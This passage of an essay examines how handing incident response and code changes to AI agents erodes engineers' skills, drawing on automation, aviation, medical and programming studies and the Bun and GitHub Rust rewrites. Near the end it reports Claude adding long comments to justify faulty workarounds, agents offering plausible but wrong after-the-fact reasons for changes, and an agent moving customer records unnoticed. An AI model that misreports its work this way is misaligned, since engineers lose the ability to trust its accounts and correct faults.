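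The calculation's weakest assumption is that every incident adds equally to the experience people need for the next one. Agents will mostly take routine incidents and leave the novel ones to people. If engineers learn nothing about diagnosing unfamiliar failures from clearing a full disk for the hundredth time, they can give up that work without getting worse at diagnosis.

Experience with one kind of problem may do little to prepare people for another. In discussing the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on learning by doing, the Minneapolis Fed's *is forgetting a problem* quotes a line saying that repeating essentially the same problem brings "sharply diminishing returns". David and Brachet found almost no sign that paramedics got faster at trauma calls by attending medical ones, such as strokes and cardiac arrests. However, Benkard estimated that about 70% of the experience of building one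 model of the L-1011 aircraft carried over to a fairly similar one.

Benkard's method of giving related work a reduced weight can be applied to incidents. Suppose 18 of the team's 20 monthly incidents are routine and 2 are novel, and the agent takes all the routine ones. If a routine incident counts as much as a novel one, the team's experience relevant to novel incidents falls by 90%, as before. If it counts for 70% as much, that experience falls by 86%, from the equivalent of 14.6 novel incidents a month to 2, and recovery still takes about 1.9 times as long. At 10%, the experience falls by 47% and recovery takes about 23% longer. At zero, the team loses no relevant experience.

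Even if each routine incident teaches engineers only a little about handling novel ones, those small lessons add up because routine incidents are much more common. How much this practice helps with novel incidents is unknown, but it is probably well above zero, because both kinds happen on the same system and so have more in common than a stroke patient and a crash victim. An engineer who clears a disk uses the same passwords and monitoring tools that a harder incident would require, and sees what the system looks like when it is nearly healthy.

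If routine incidents teach little, people have to learn from novel ones, and there may be only a handful of those a year. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations learn from so few events. One way is to get more out of each event by examining it in detail and collecting several interpretations of it. Organizations can also study near misses and events that could have happened as if they were experience. An operations team may learn more from spending two days on one outage than from fixing fifty full disks.

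But a team that studies a single event cannot easily tell if it has drawn the wrong lesson. March and colleagues describe a tension between reaching an interpretation that everyone accepts and reaching one that is correct, and they say the methods they observed do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. After the login outage, the ticket company's engineers could readily agree that the search store had been too small. They would buy more storage and write a runbook for the next time it fills up. It would be more useful, and more awkward, to conclude that an agent had moved customer records in April without anyone on the team knowing. Both accounts are true, but the first prepares the team only for a repeat of the same outage.

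Agents could make this kind of learning easier or harder. They can assemble the timeline of an outage in minutes, which leaves people more time to think about it, but they can also supply a fluent explanation before anyone has formed a view. In *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart*, a Texas McCombs interview about her research, Sirkka Jarvenpaa argues that organizations learn through discussion and disagreement, and that quick answers from machines can displace both. This matters particularly for hunches, which people often cannot put into words until they talk them over with someone. She draws on a broad reading of other research and does not measure how much learning is lost. Still, a team that accepts the agent's account of an outage and closes the ticket learns very little from it, and has few other chances to learn.

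### When repairing the AI takes the knowledge it displaced

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent works reliably while people lose practice. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) examines what happens when the AI itself goes out of date. It contrasts machine learning with older, rule-based software, which management researchers have regarded as a stable store of knowledge. A machine learning model makes predictions from patterns in past data, so its predictions gradually get worse when the world changes and the data no longer match it. This is known as model drift, and people have to repair the model when it occurs.

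*The AI knowledge trap* (2026), from the University of Passau, illustrates the theory with quality control in a factory. Experienced inspectors judge which parts are faulty, and the company trains a model on their judgments. Once the model takes over, the inspectors use their expertise less and forget some of it or leave, while new employees never learn as much. If the factory then switches to a different coating, and marks that used to indicate a crack are now harmless, the model will keep rejecting good parts. To repair it, the company needs people who can label new examples, decide which features still matter, and recognize which of the model's predictions are wrong, but these skills have declined since the model took over.

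A poor repair makes the model worse, and the next repair starts from that worse model. Gerlach adds that employees who accept an outdated model's decisions without question may come to share its mistakes. The remaining expertise is then wrong as well as scarce, and the company may not notice because the people who would check the model agree with it.

Gerlach and Lange built their theory from existing research on organizations and computer science and collected no new data, so it shows how such a spiral could happen but not how often it does or how long it takes. The estimates of forgetting offer some support for the step in which expertise fades. The later steps, in which faded expertise leads to worse repairs and worse models, still need testing.

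It is also unclear how well the theory fits AI agents. The factory has to retrain its own inspection model, but a company that uses an agent normally gets the AI model from a vendor, which updates it for all its customers at once. The vendor draws on expertise from outside the customer's company, so the agent can learn about a new version of a database even if the customer's database engineer left a year ago. An agent can also read the current code and logs before it acts, so it depends less on old training data than the inspection model does. The spiral therefore looks much weaker for general technical knowledge.

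The need for employees to stay in practice is stronger for knowledge that exists only inside the organization. The vendor does not know that the ticket company's bank rejects payments for ten minutes every night, or that a strange-looking time limit comes from an agreement with a concert hall. The agent gets such facts from runbooks and instructions that employees write, and these go out of date just as a model does. The agent can correct some of them by comparing them with the code, but it cannot recover a reason that nobody wrote down. If Ines no longer deals with the bank, nobody may be able to tell that the instructions are wrong. Updates from the vendor create a similar need, because someone has to judge whether the new version still does the right thing on this system.

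People lose practice whenever the agent does the work, even if the agent is perfectly maintained and its model hasn't drifted. Improving the agent could speed up the loss. If a better version handles 99% of incidents instead of 90%, people's experience eventually falls by another nine-tenths, to 1% of what it was before the agent. On the 80% curve, an incident that once took them an hour would then take almost four and a half hours.

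## How individual skills fade and why newcomers may not gain them

The forgetting formula represents a team's experience as a single number, so it cannot distinguish an engineer who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault from one who never learned. It also predicts no slowdown on the day an agent takes over, because nobody has forgotten anything yet. But even that early, people who supervise automation can struggle to resume control if they have lost track of what the system is doing.

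### Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists recognized this problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it for operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers may see human operators as unreliable and so automate as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Because the easy work has been automated, most of what they still do by hand is hard.

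When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than on a normal day, but they are likely to have less because they no longer practice. People recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that operators develop a working knowledge of a plant only by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom lessons without practical exercises are a poor substitute, because trainees don't remember much of what they can't connect to a task. Lack of practice also makes diagnosis harder. If the plant responds oddly to a correction, a practiced operator can take that as a sign of a fault, but an operator who is out of practice may have misjudged the correction and can't be sure.

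Having people monitor the automation does not solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for only about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And companies often install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

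Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training people.

The first operators of an automated plant can hide the problem because they used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that they were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A company could automate, see its staff handle failures well for several years and wrongly conclude that automation had done no harm. Friedrichsen argues in *AI and the ironies of automation* that companies using AI agents are now in this early period. The people overseeing the agents learned the work by doing it, and their successors will not have that chance. The article is a practitioner's commentary without data. Bainbridge also reasons from scattered studies and does not measure how much slower operators become, so the argument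 needs experimental support.

### Losing track, losing a skill and never learning it

Bainbridge's argument combines three effects that can look the same during an outage, when observers see only a slow responder. They take different amounts of time to develop and to repair.

Delegation lowers operators' awareness of the system's present state. Operators who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing, which Bainbridge calls working storage. The picture consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions they have already made, such as "that tank will be full by noon, so I'll slow the pump at eleven". It takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken by an alarm about a system that an agent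 has run all week has not had time to build that picture.

Skill decay means losing a skill. Marek at the ticket company has lost some of his if he could once trace a login fault through the logs in five minutes but now has to look up the commands and guess what the error messages mean. Skill non-formation means never acquiring a skill because there is no longer a chance to practice it. Wen, who relies on the agent for database questions, may never have learned to diagnose a slow database.

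A responder can rebuild awareness during an outage in perhaps half an hour. Marek would probably need some days of practice to regain his lost skills, which is usually quicker than learning them the first time. Wen would need as long as Joyce originally took to learn them. An outage may therefore last somewhat longer than it used to if the engineer responding is capable but uninformed, and it could last until somebody finds outside help if only Wen is available at the start.

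### Taking over from automation that fails

Laboratory experiments are good evidence on awareness because they are too short for people to forget a skill. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or decides in place of a human expert. The program then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

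Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of automation, which MITRE summarizes in a review of automation in aviation. At the lowest level, people worked without any automation. At the next three, the system suggested and the person decided, the system acted once the person agreed, or the system acted unless the person vetoed it. At the highest level, the system did everything. An agent that drafts a fix and waits for an engineer to approve it is at the middle level, and an agent that repairs the login service overnight is at the highest.

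People who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris think people most likely lost awareness because they had switched from working things out to passively receiving the results. If they are right, having an engineer make some of the decisions would keep them more aware than showing them more dashboards.

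Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the data from 18 experiments to see whether this pattern holds more generally. They ranked each arrangement by its degree of automation, which rises when automation takes on later stages of a task or when the person has less say within a stage. For example, a program that chooses a repair ranks above one that only gathers the logs. With a higher degree of automation, routine performance improved and workload fell. But people were less aware of the situation and did worse when the automation failed, a trade-off that a company's average recovery time can hide.

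Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings predict much about complex workplaces. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experimental data, so researchers should start by observing real settings. This is a reasonable objection to using the size of a laboratory effect to forecast how much slower an operations team would be, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the team would be slower. A responder has more to catch up on in a complex system, so lost awareness might well do more harm there than in a simple navigation task.

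### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

To study skill decay, researchers need people who have worked with automation for years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, including 623 in the past year. Casner and colleagues switched off different parts of the automation and counted how often each pilot strayed from an assigned course, speed or altitude.

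Most of the pilots' hand-flying was good. They missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments during the arrival when they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. They missed 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced flying without either aid. The pilots had more trouble during a missed approach, the busy minutes after a pilot breaks off a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

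The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and deciding which step came next. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Their altitude errors while hand-flying the arrival had averaged less than 1,000 feet. Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument faults, then introduced faults. The pilots had to notice that a reading was wrong and confirm it by comparing instruments around the cockpit. This task also caused frequent and significant problems.

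Recognizing those instrument faults is the part of the experiment most like diagnosis. A pilot who compares two altimeters to find out which one is wrong does much the same thing as an engineer who checks whether a database is slow or the monitoring is faulty. Hand-flying is closer to typing the command that restarts a server. By this analogy, an engineer who has worked alongside an agent for years could still carry out a repair but would be worse at working out which repair to make. Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate too, particularly fine timing, but the pilots did better there than her argument would suggest.

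Casner and colleagues compared their results with a 1971 study of people who had learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. Those people kept their scanning and control skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognize abnormal situations declined significantly. The 747 pilots were still spending hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit, with a duty to check what the flight computer was doing, but this was not enough to keep the latter two skills sharp.

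Attention may explain part of this. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying entirely by hand. Performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how often a pilot's thoughts wandered while the automation was on. People who actively follow what the automation does may therefore keep more of their skill, though the pilots who follow it most closely may also have been better to begin with.

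Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they could not show how good any of them used to be. Decay is still the natural explanation, because all 16 said they had once had considerable training in the older method of navigation and no longer practiced it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Researchers have measured the skills of doctors who perform colonoscopies before and after the introduction of AI that marks possible growths on the live video. One measure of these doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

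Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors detect adenomas during colonoscopy. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed both sets. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after exposure to AI.

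That is a large drop in a short time, particularly since these doctors still performed every examination themselves. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so according to the review, the season, a trend over time or a change in the kind of patient could explain it. For example, if doctors began sending the patients most likely to have adenomas to the rooms with AI, the rate in the other rooms would fall even if no one lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, and the drop remained.

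*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it requires no laboratory test. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' rate after AI was practically the same as their rate before it.

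Two features of the trial limit what it can rule out. The experienced doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Their results are also compatible with a lasting drop of up to about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop that appears only while people still have the tool most of the time could come from a habit, such as waiting for the box to appear on the screen, which would fade once the tool was gone for good. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study that found doctors move their eyes less when they use the AI.

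An organization whose agent breaks down is in the same situation as in the Polish case. Its engineers have the agent on Monday, lose it on Tuesday and expect it back on Wednesday. Even if their underlying skill is intact and their performance would recover within weeks, that would be too late to help with Tuesday's outage.

Other contrary results come from longer or earlier exposure. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that doctors' detection without AI held steady for three years after AI was introduced, and that the best doctors kept improving. But doctors can gain skill over three years for many reasons, which could mask a loss caused by AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI and found that those trained with it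 later did better on their own. The group was very small, but the result is evidence that a tool can teach trainees by showing them what they missed. An operations agent that only reports that it has fixed the problem gives an engineer much less to learn from.

### Programmers who learn with and without AI

Endoscopists already know how to recognize what they are looking for. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place, using a randomized experiment with 52 programmers. All of them used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the whole answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

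The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to identify and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them. An assistant that prevents errors removes practice in dealing with them, which is Bainbridge's argument applied to a task of about half an hour.

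More than half of the programmers had at least seven years of experience, and those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced programmers can therefore fail to gain new skills too. When an agent builds a service that no engineer has worked on, like the ticket company's email service, everyone on the team is new to it.

How people used the assistant was strongly related to what they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

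| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
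| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI. They spent only a few minutes longer than those who handed everything to the AI. This is the most hopeful result in the experiment, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked how the code works may have been better learners anyway.

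The bottom row is the most worrying for recovery. When these programmers hit errors, as people do in an incident, they kept asking the assistant to deal with them, and they took the longest and learned the least.

Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, points out that their scores may not predict longer-term skill. The assistant was a chatbot built on an older model, GPT-4o, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, because people would not even have to think about how to phrase a question.

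In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code from memory and added features to it without the agent.

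The students with the agent produced a better game but understood it less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a large gap. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next request. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. Many companies expect engineers to stay familiar with a system by reviewing agents' changes. These results suggest that reviewing helps but does not fully replace writing the code.

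The result for adding features was more mixed. Students who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. But when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose games had been equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. In this small game, the better code roughly made up for the students' weaker understanding of it. A team that takes over from an agent could likewise have a sounder system than it would have built itself, but know less about how it works.

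The students also could not look at their code while answering, though a responder normally can. For some questions, Balepur and colleagues showed them short pieces of it and asked what would happen if a piece changed. The agent group did not reliably do worse on those questions. People who can see the code may quickly recover some of their understanding, at least when the whole program fits in three files.

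Resolving novel incidents also requires persistence. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In one, people solved a series of fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then everyone solved three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

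Liu and colleagues realized that their rules for excluding people had probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI, which would exaggerate the gap. They repeated the experiment with a test beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the group without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. These two groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, and that choice may reflect motivation.

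Participants received the same pay whether or not they solved anything. An engineer with a broken website has much stronger reasons to keep going, so the results on giving up may not apply to engineers. The findings on how people used AI are more persuasive because Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practice and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records looked more typical of the AI era tended to gain skill more slowly. There was no such link among users on the rosters of two elite contests, one of them for university students. Among newer users who reached the university contest, a larger shift toward AI-era practice patterns was associated with better performance without AI. One explanation is that these contests admit only people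 who used AI to practice more effectively, and exclude those who used it to avoid practicing. Most operations teams have no equivalent of a contest that bans AI, so they could not easily tell from engineers' output which of them had used AI in which way.

AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay about it in supervised sessions, with or without AI. Those with AI learned more on several measures. Contractor and Reyes warn that they tested only one academic task, and that the overall effect could still be negative if students mostly use AI to avoid effort elsewhere. The students' goal was also to understand the topic, whereas an engineer who asks an agent to restore a service wants it running again and learns how it works only incidentally,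 if at all.

### Where the next experts would come from

Even if AI doesn't dull experienced engineers' skills, an organization still needs to replace those who leave. Most replacements have traditionally learned by helping someone more experienced. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, found that a new technology can end this arrangement without anyone intending it.

For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Beane observed surgery at five hospitals for two years and interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees take part from the start and do more as they improve. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can control the instruments alone from a console, so trainees had far fewer chances to operate, and only a minority became competent. Those who did had often specialized early and trained less broadly, rehearsed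 with simulations and videos, and operated with less supervision than the rules required.

Trainees lost their practice simply because the expert no longer needed their help, even though the robots made no decisions and performed no surgery on their own. The same thing happens when a senior engineer gives an agent the small jobs that used to go to a junior colleague, even if the senior engineer understands every line the agent writes. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Beane says that senior software engineers often work faster and better with AI, while younger ones lose the collaboration with experts from which they would have learned.

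Companies may also hire fewer juniors. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from payroll records that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline remained when they allowed for events that affected a whole company, such as falling sales.

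Economists dispute whether AI caused the decline among young programmers. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring spree, both of which could have hurt young programmers in particular. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption to the US labor market as a whole in the almost three years after ChatGPT's release, but a decline limited to young people in a few occupations could be too small to show up there. Both analyses date from 2025, before companies delegated as much of their code to agents as they do now.

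If companies hire fewer junior engineers now, they will have fewer experts to handle recovery later, whatever caused the drop in hiring. The cause does affect how long the shortage would last. If high interest rates caused the drop, hiring should pick up when rates fall, and only one generation of engineers would be small. If agents have replaced the work that juniors did, each later generation could be just as small.

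Hiring figures also miss juniors who get jobs but learn less in them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock-formation gap. Companies and researchers can readily observe how people use their existing skills, because that shows up in output, but they have little data on whether the next generation is forming those skills. The paper says current measurements would be slow to reveal AI eroding learning on a large scale, but it does not claim that this is already happening.

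The ticket company shows how long that could take. Five of its six engineers ran the systems before the agent arrived, and Wen did not. If one of the five left each year and each replacement learned the way Wen did, half the team would still have experience from before the agent after two years, and someone could probably handle most failures. After five years, nobody would have that experience. The company would have six engineers throughout, but its record in the first two years would be a poor guide to how it would cope in the sixth.

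## Why systems changed by agents are harder for people to diagnose

To diagnose a fault, an engineer needs an accurate picture of the system as well as the skill to investigate it. Marek could be as good at tracing faults as ever and still look for the login records in the wrong place, because the ticket company's agent moved them in April. People have always had to repair code written by people who have since left, but an agent may make a change that no person ever understood.

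### Naur's view of a program as a theory

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of something when they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

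Programmers who have a theory of a program know what each part of it deals with in the real world, why it was written that way, and how to meet a new demand without spoiling the design. Naur thought documentation could never fully convey this. At the ticket company, Ines knows that the payments service pauses for ten minutes every night because the bank rejects payments then, so she would object if somebody removed the pause to speed things up.

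In one of Naur's examples, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the company's staff, but still regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

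Naur said that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people discover that it is dead when they need to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. He called re-establishing the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and thought a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh. By this definition, the ticket company's email service has been dead from the start, because the agent built it and no engineer has worked on it.

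Agents can now explain code, justify a design and propose a change that fits it. Those are Naur's own tests for having a theory of a program, so his belief that only people could have one is harder to defend. But even if an agent has a theory while it works, the company's engineers don't, and a later session usually has to rebuild it from the code and any notes.

"Strictly impossible" is also too strong in practice. Naur argued from his own experience and that of people he had talked to. He accepted that a new team might, with some difficulty, build a different theory that did not quite match the code. Responders rarely need the whole theory. Rosa could have started fixing the login outage if she had known only that the records had moved to the search store and that the store was full.

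### What engineers can learn from the records

Engineers diagnosing a failure mainly want to know what changed, why it changed and what else depends on it. The code shows the system as it is now, and logs record events as it runs. Each saved change to the code, called a commit, comes with a short message from its author. If an agent made the change, there may also be a transcript with the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and what it wrote as it worked.

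| Record | What changed | Why | What else depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Only the end result | Only if a comment explains it | Which parts call each other, but not what customers have come to rely on |
| Logs | When the system began to behave differently | Rarely | Sometimes, if one failure follows another |
| Commit messages | Each change to the code, with its date | If the author gave a reason | Rarely |
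| Agent transcripts | Every command, including those that left no trace in the code | The instructions and the agent's stated reasons | What the agent checked, but not what it overlooked |

A full transcript can make an agent's work easier to investigate than a person's, since few engineers write down every command they type. Rosa could have learned from the April transcript where the login records went, but only if the company had kept it for eight months and she had been able to find it while the agent was down.

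Rosa might not have learned from the transcript why the records were in the search store. Suppose someone asked the agent to make login faster, and it put the records there because that store already existed. Nobody compared that choice with the alternatives, so there is no further reason to find. Rosa can't know this during an outage, so she has to consider that moving the records back might break something.

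### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Two projects from 2026 show how much code agents can now change at once. One is the translation of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

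GitHub rebuilt the runtime of its Copilot agent, the software that runs the agent's sessions and tools. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the result at 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub led most of the work, with a team supporting him, over about three and a half months. The project took roughly three weeks of his time and $120,000 in AI costs, and he thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

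Neither engineer could have read all the new code carefully. The Bun change added just over a million lines, which would take 35 eight-hour days to read at one line a second, much too fast for a proper review. At that rate, GitHub's 800,000 lines would take almost 28 days, and Toub spent about 15 working days on the entire project. His teammates also reviewed the work, but no human read all of it, according to Jovanović (2026) in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

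Sumner had Claude do most of the close reading. At least two separate copies reviewed each piece of new code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that looked plausible and passed the compiler's checks but would have freed memory while another component was still using it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and read a lot of the code himself alongside the Zig original. When something kept going wrong, he changed the agents' instructions rather than correcting the code by hand.

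Reviewing a million lines this way is sensible and may well catch more errors than a tired person would, but the engineer mostly learns how the agents tend to go wrong. That is of limited use to someone diagnosing a problem in a particular file.

Tests provided most of the remaining assurance. Sumner merged the translation into the main code only after Bun's more than 60,000 tests passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. He knows of 19 things the translation broke, a small number for a change of this size, and all have since been fixed.

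Sumner also argues that the team can still maintain Bun, because the translation is so literal that anyone who understands the old code understands the new. That is a good reason to translate literally, but the resemblance can also mislead people. Most of the 19 faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in the Zig version added a file to a list and checked the result. The Rust version of that line is left out of release builds, so users' copies never added the file, and a feature stopped working for some users. Developers' test copies included the line and worked correctly. An engineer who knew the old line well would have had good reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

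How the changes arrive also affects how easily people can trace a fault. GitHub's team made theirs in 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code, and kept releasing new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). If a fault appears, an engineer can test the version from halfway through the project to see which half contains the cause, then keep halving the remainder until about seven tests have narrowed the 128 requests to one. If those requests contained all the new code, each averages 6,250 lines, which is a lot to search but possible.

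Claude translated all of Bun's files from Zig before any of the new code worked. There were no earlier working versions of the new code to test, so repeatedly halving the version history to find a fault can often trace it only to the translation as a whole. The team can then compare a suspect file with the Zig original, as long as the two still correspond.

### Who could repair them without AI

Companies can't count on having access to the agent that did the work. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that when Gergely met Sumner to ask about the rewrite, the model used for it was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls.

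Bun's team could probably repair most faults without AI today. Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, before AI could write code like this. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a critical reply, Zig's creator Kelley (2026) recalls that Sumner took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve and learned a great deal from them. What he learned helped him judge Claude's translation. But the team plans to rework the literal translation into more typical Rust, which will make the old code a poorer guide to the new. Engineers who join later may never have read the old code.

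To diagnose failures in the new runtime, GitHub can turn to Toub, the colleagues who reviewed it and the people who knew the old one. They are probably enough for many failures. However, Toub spent three weeks on work that would have taken a team a year or more, and the people on that team would have learned a lot about the runtime by writing it.

Both companies have also used an agent to rewrite software that the agent runs on. Claude Code, which Sumner used for the rewrite, has run on the new version of Bun since June, and GitHub used Copilot to rewrite the software that runs Copilot. A serious fault in either program could disable the agent that engineers would normally use to fix it. They could switch to an older version or another company's agent, provided somebody has checked beforehand that this works.

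Changes kept coming after the rewrite. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, a skeptical developer's account, Lockwood (2026) counted the open pull requests from Bun's automated contributor. There were 1,277 on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27, a net increase of about 67 a day. This suggests that agents were proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them. It does not show that people were approving code they had not read, because these changes were not yet part of Bun. But a team in that position will be tempted to read less carefully or to let agents approve more of the changes.

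### Explanations written afterward

An agent can also give the wrong reason for a change it made. If the ticket company's engineers ask their agent in December why it moved the login records in April, it usually won't remember the move. Unless it can retrieve the transcript, it will read the code as a newcomer would and suggest a likely reason, such as reducing the load on the database. That reason may fit the code and still be wrong. Even the transcript contains only the reasons the agent wrote down, which may leave out something that influenced its choice.

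Agents can also leave misleading explanations in the code. During the Bun rewrite, Claude began adding suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. If he had not noticed, an engineer reading one of those comments during an incident might have assumed the workaround had been carefully considered and left the faulty code alone.

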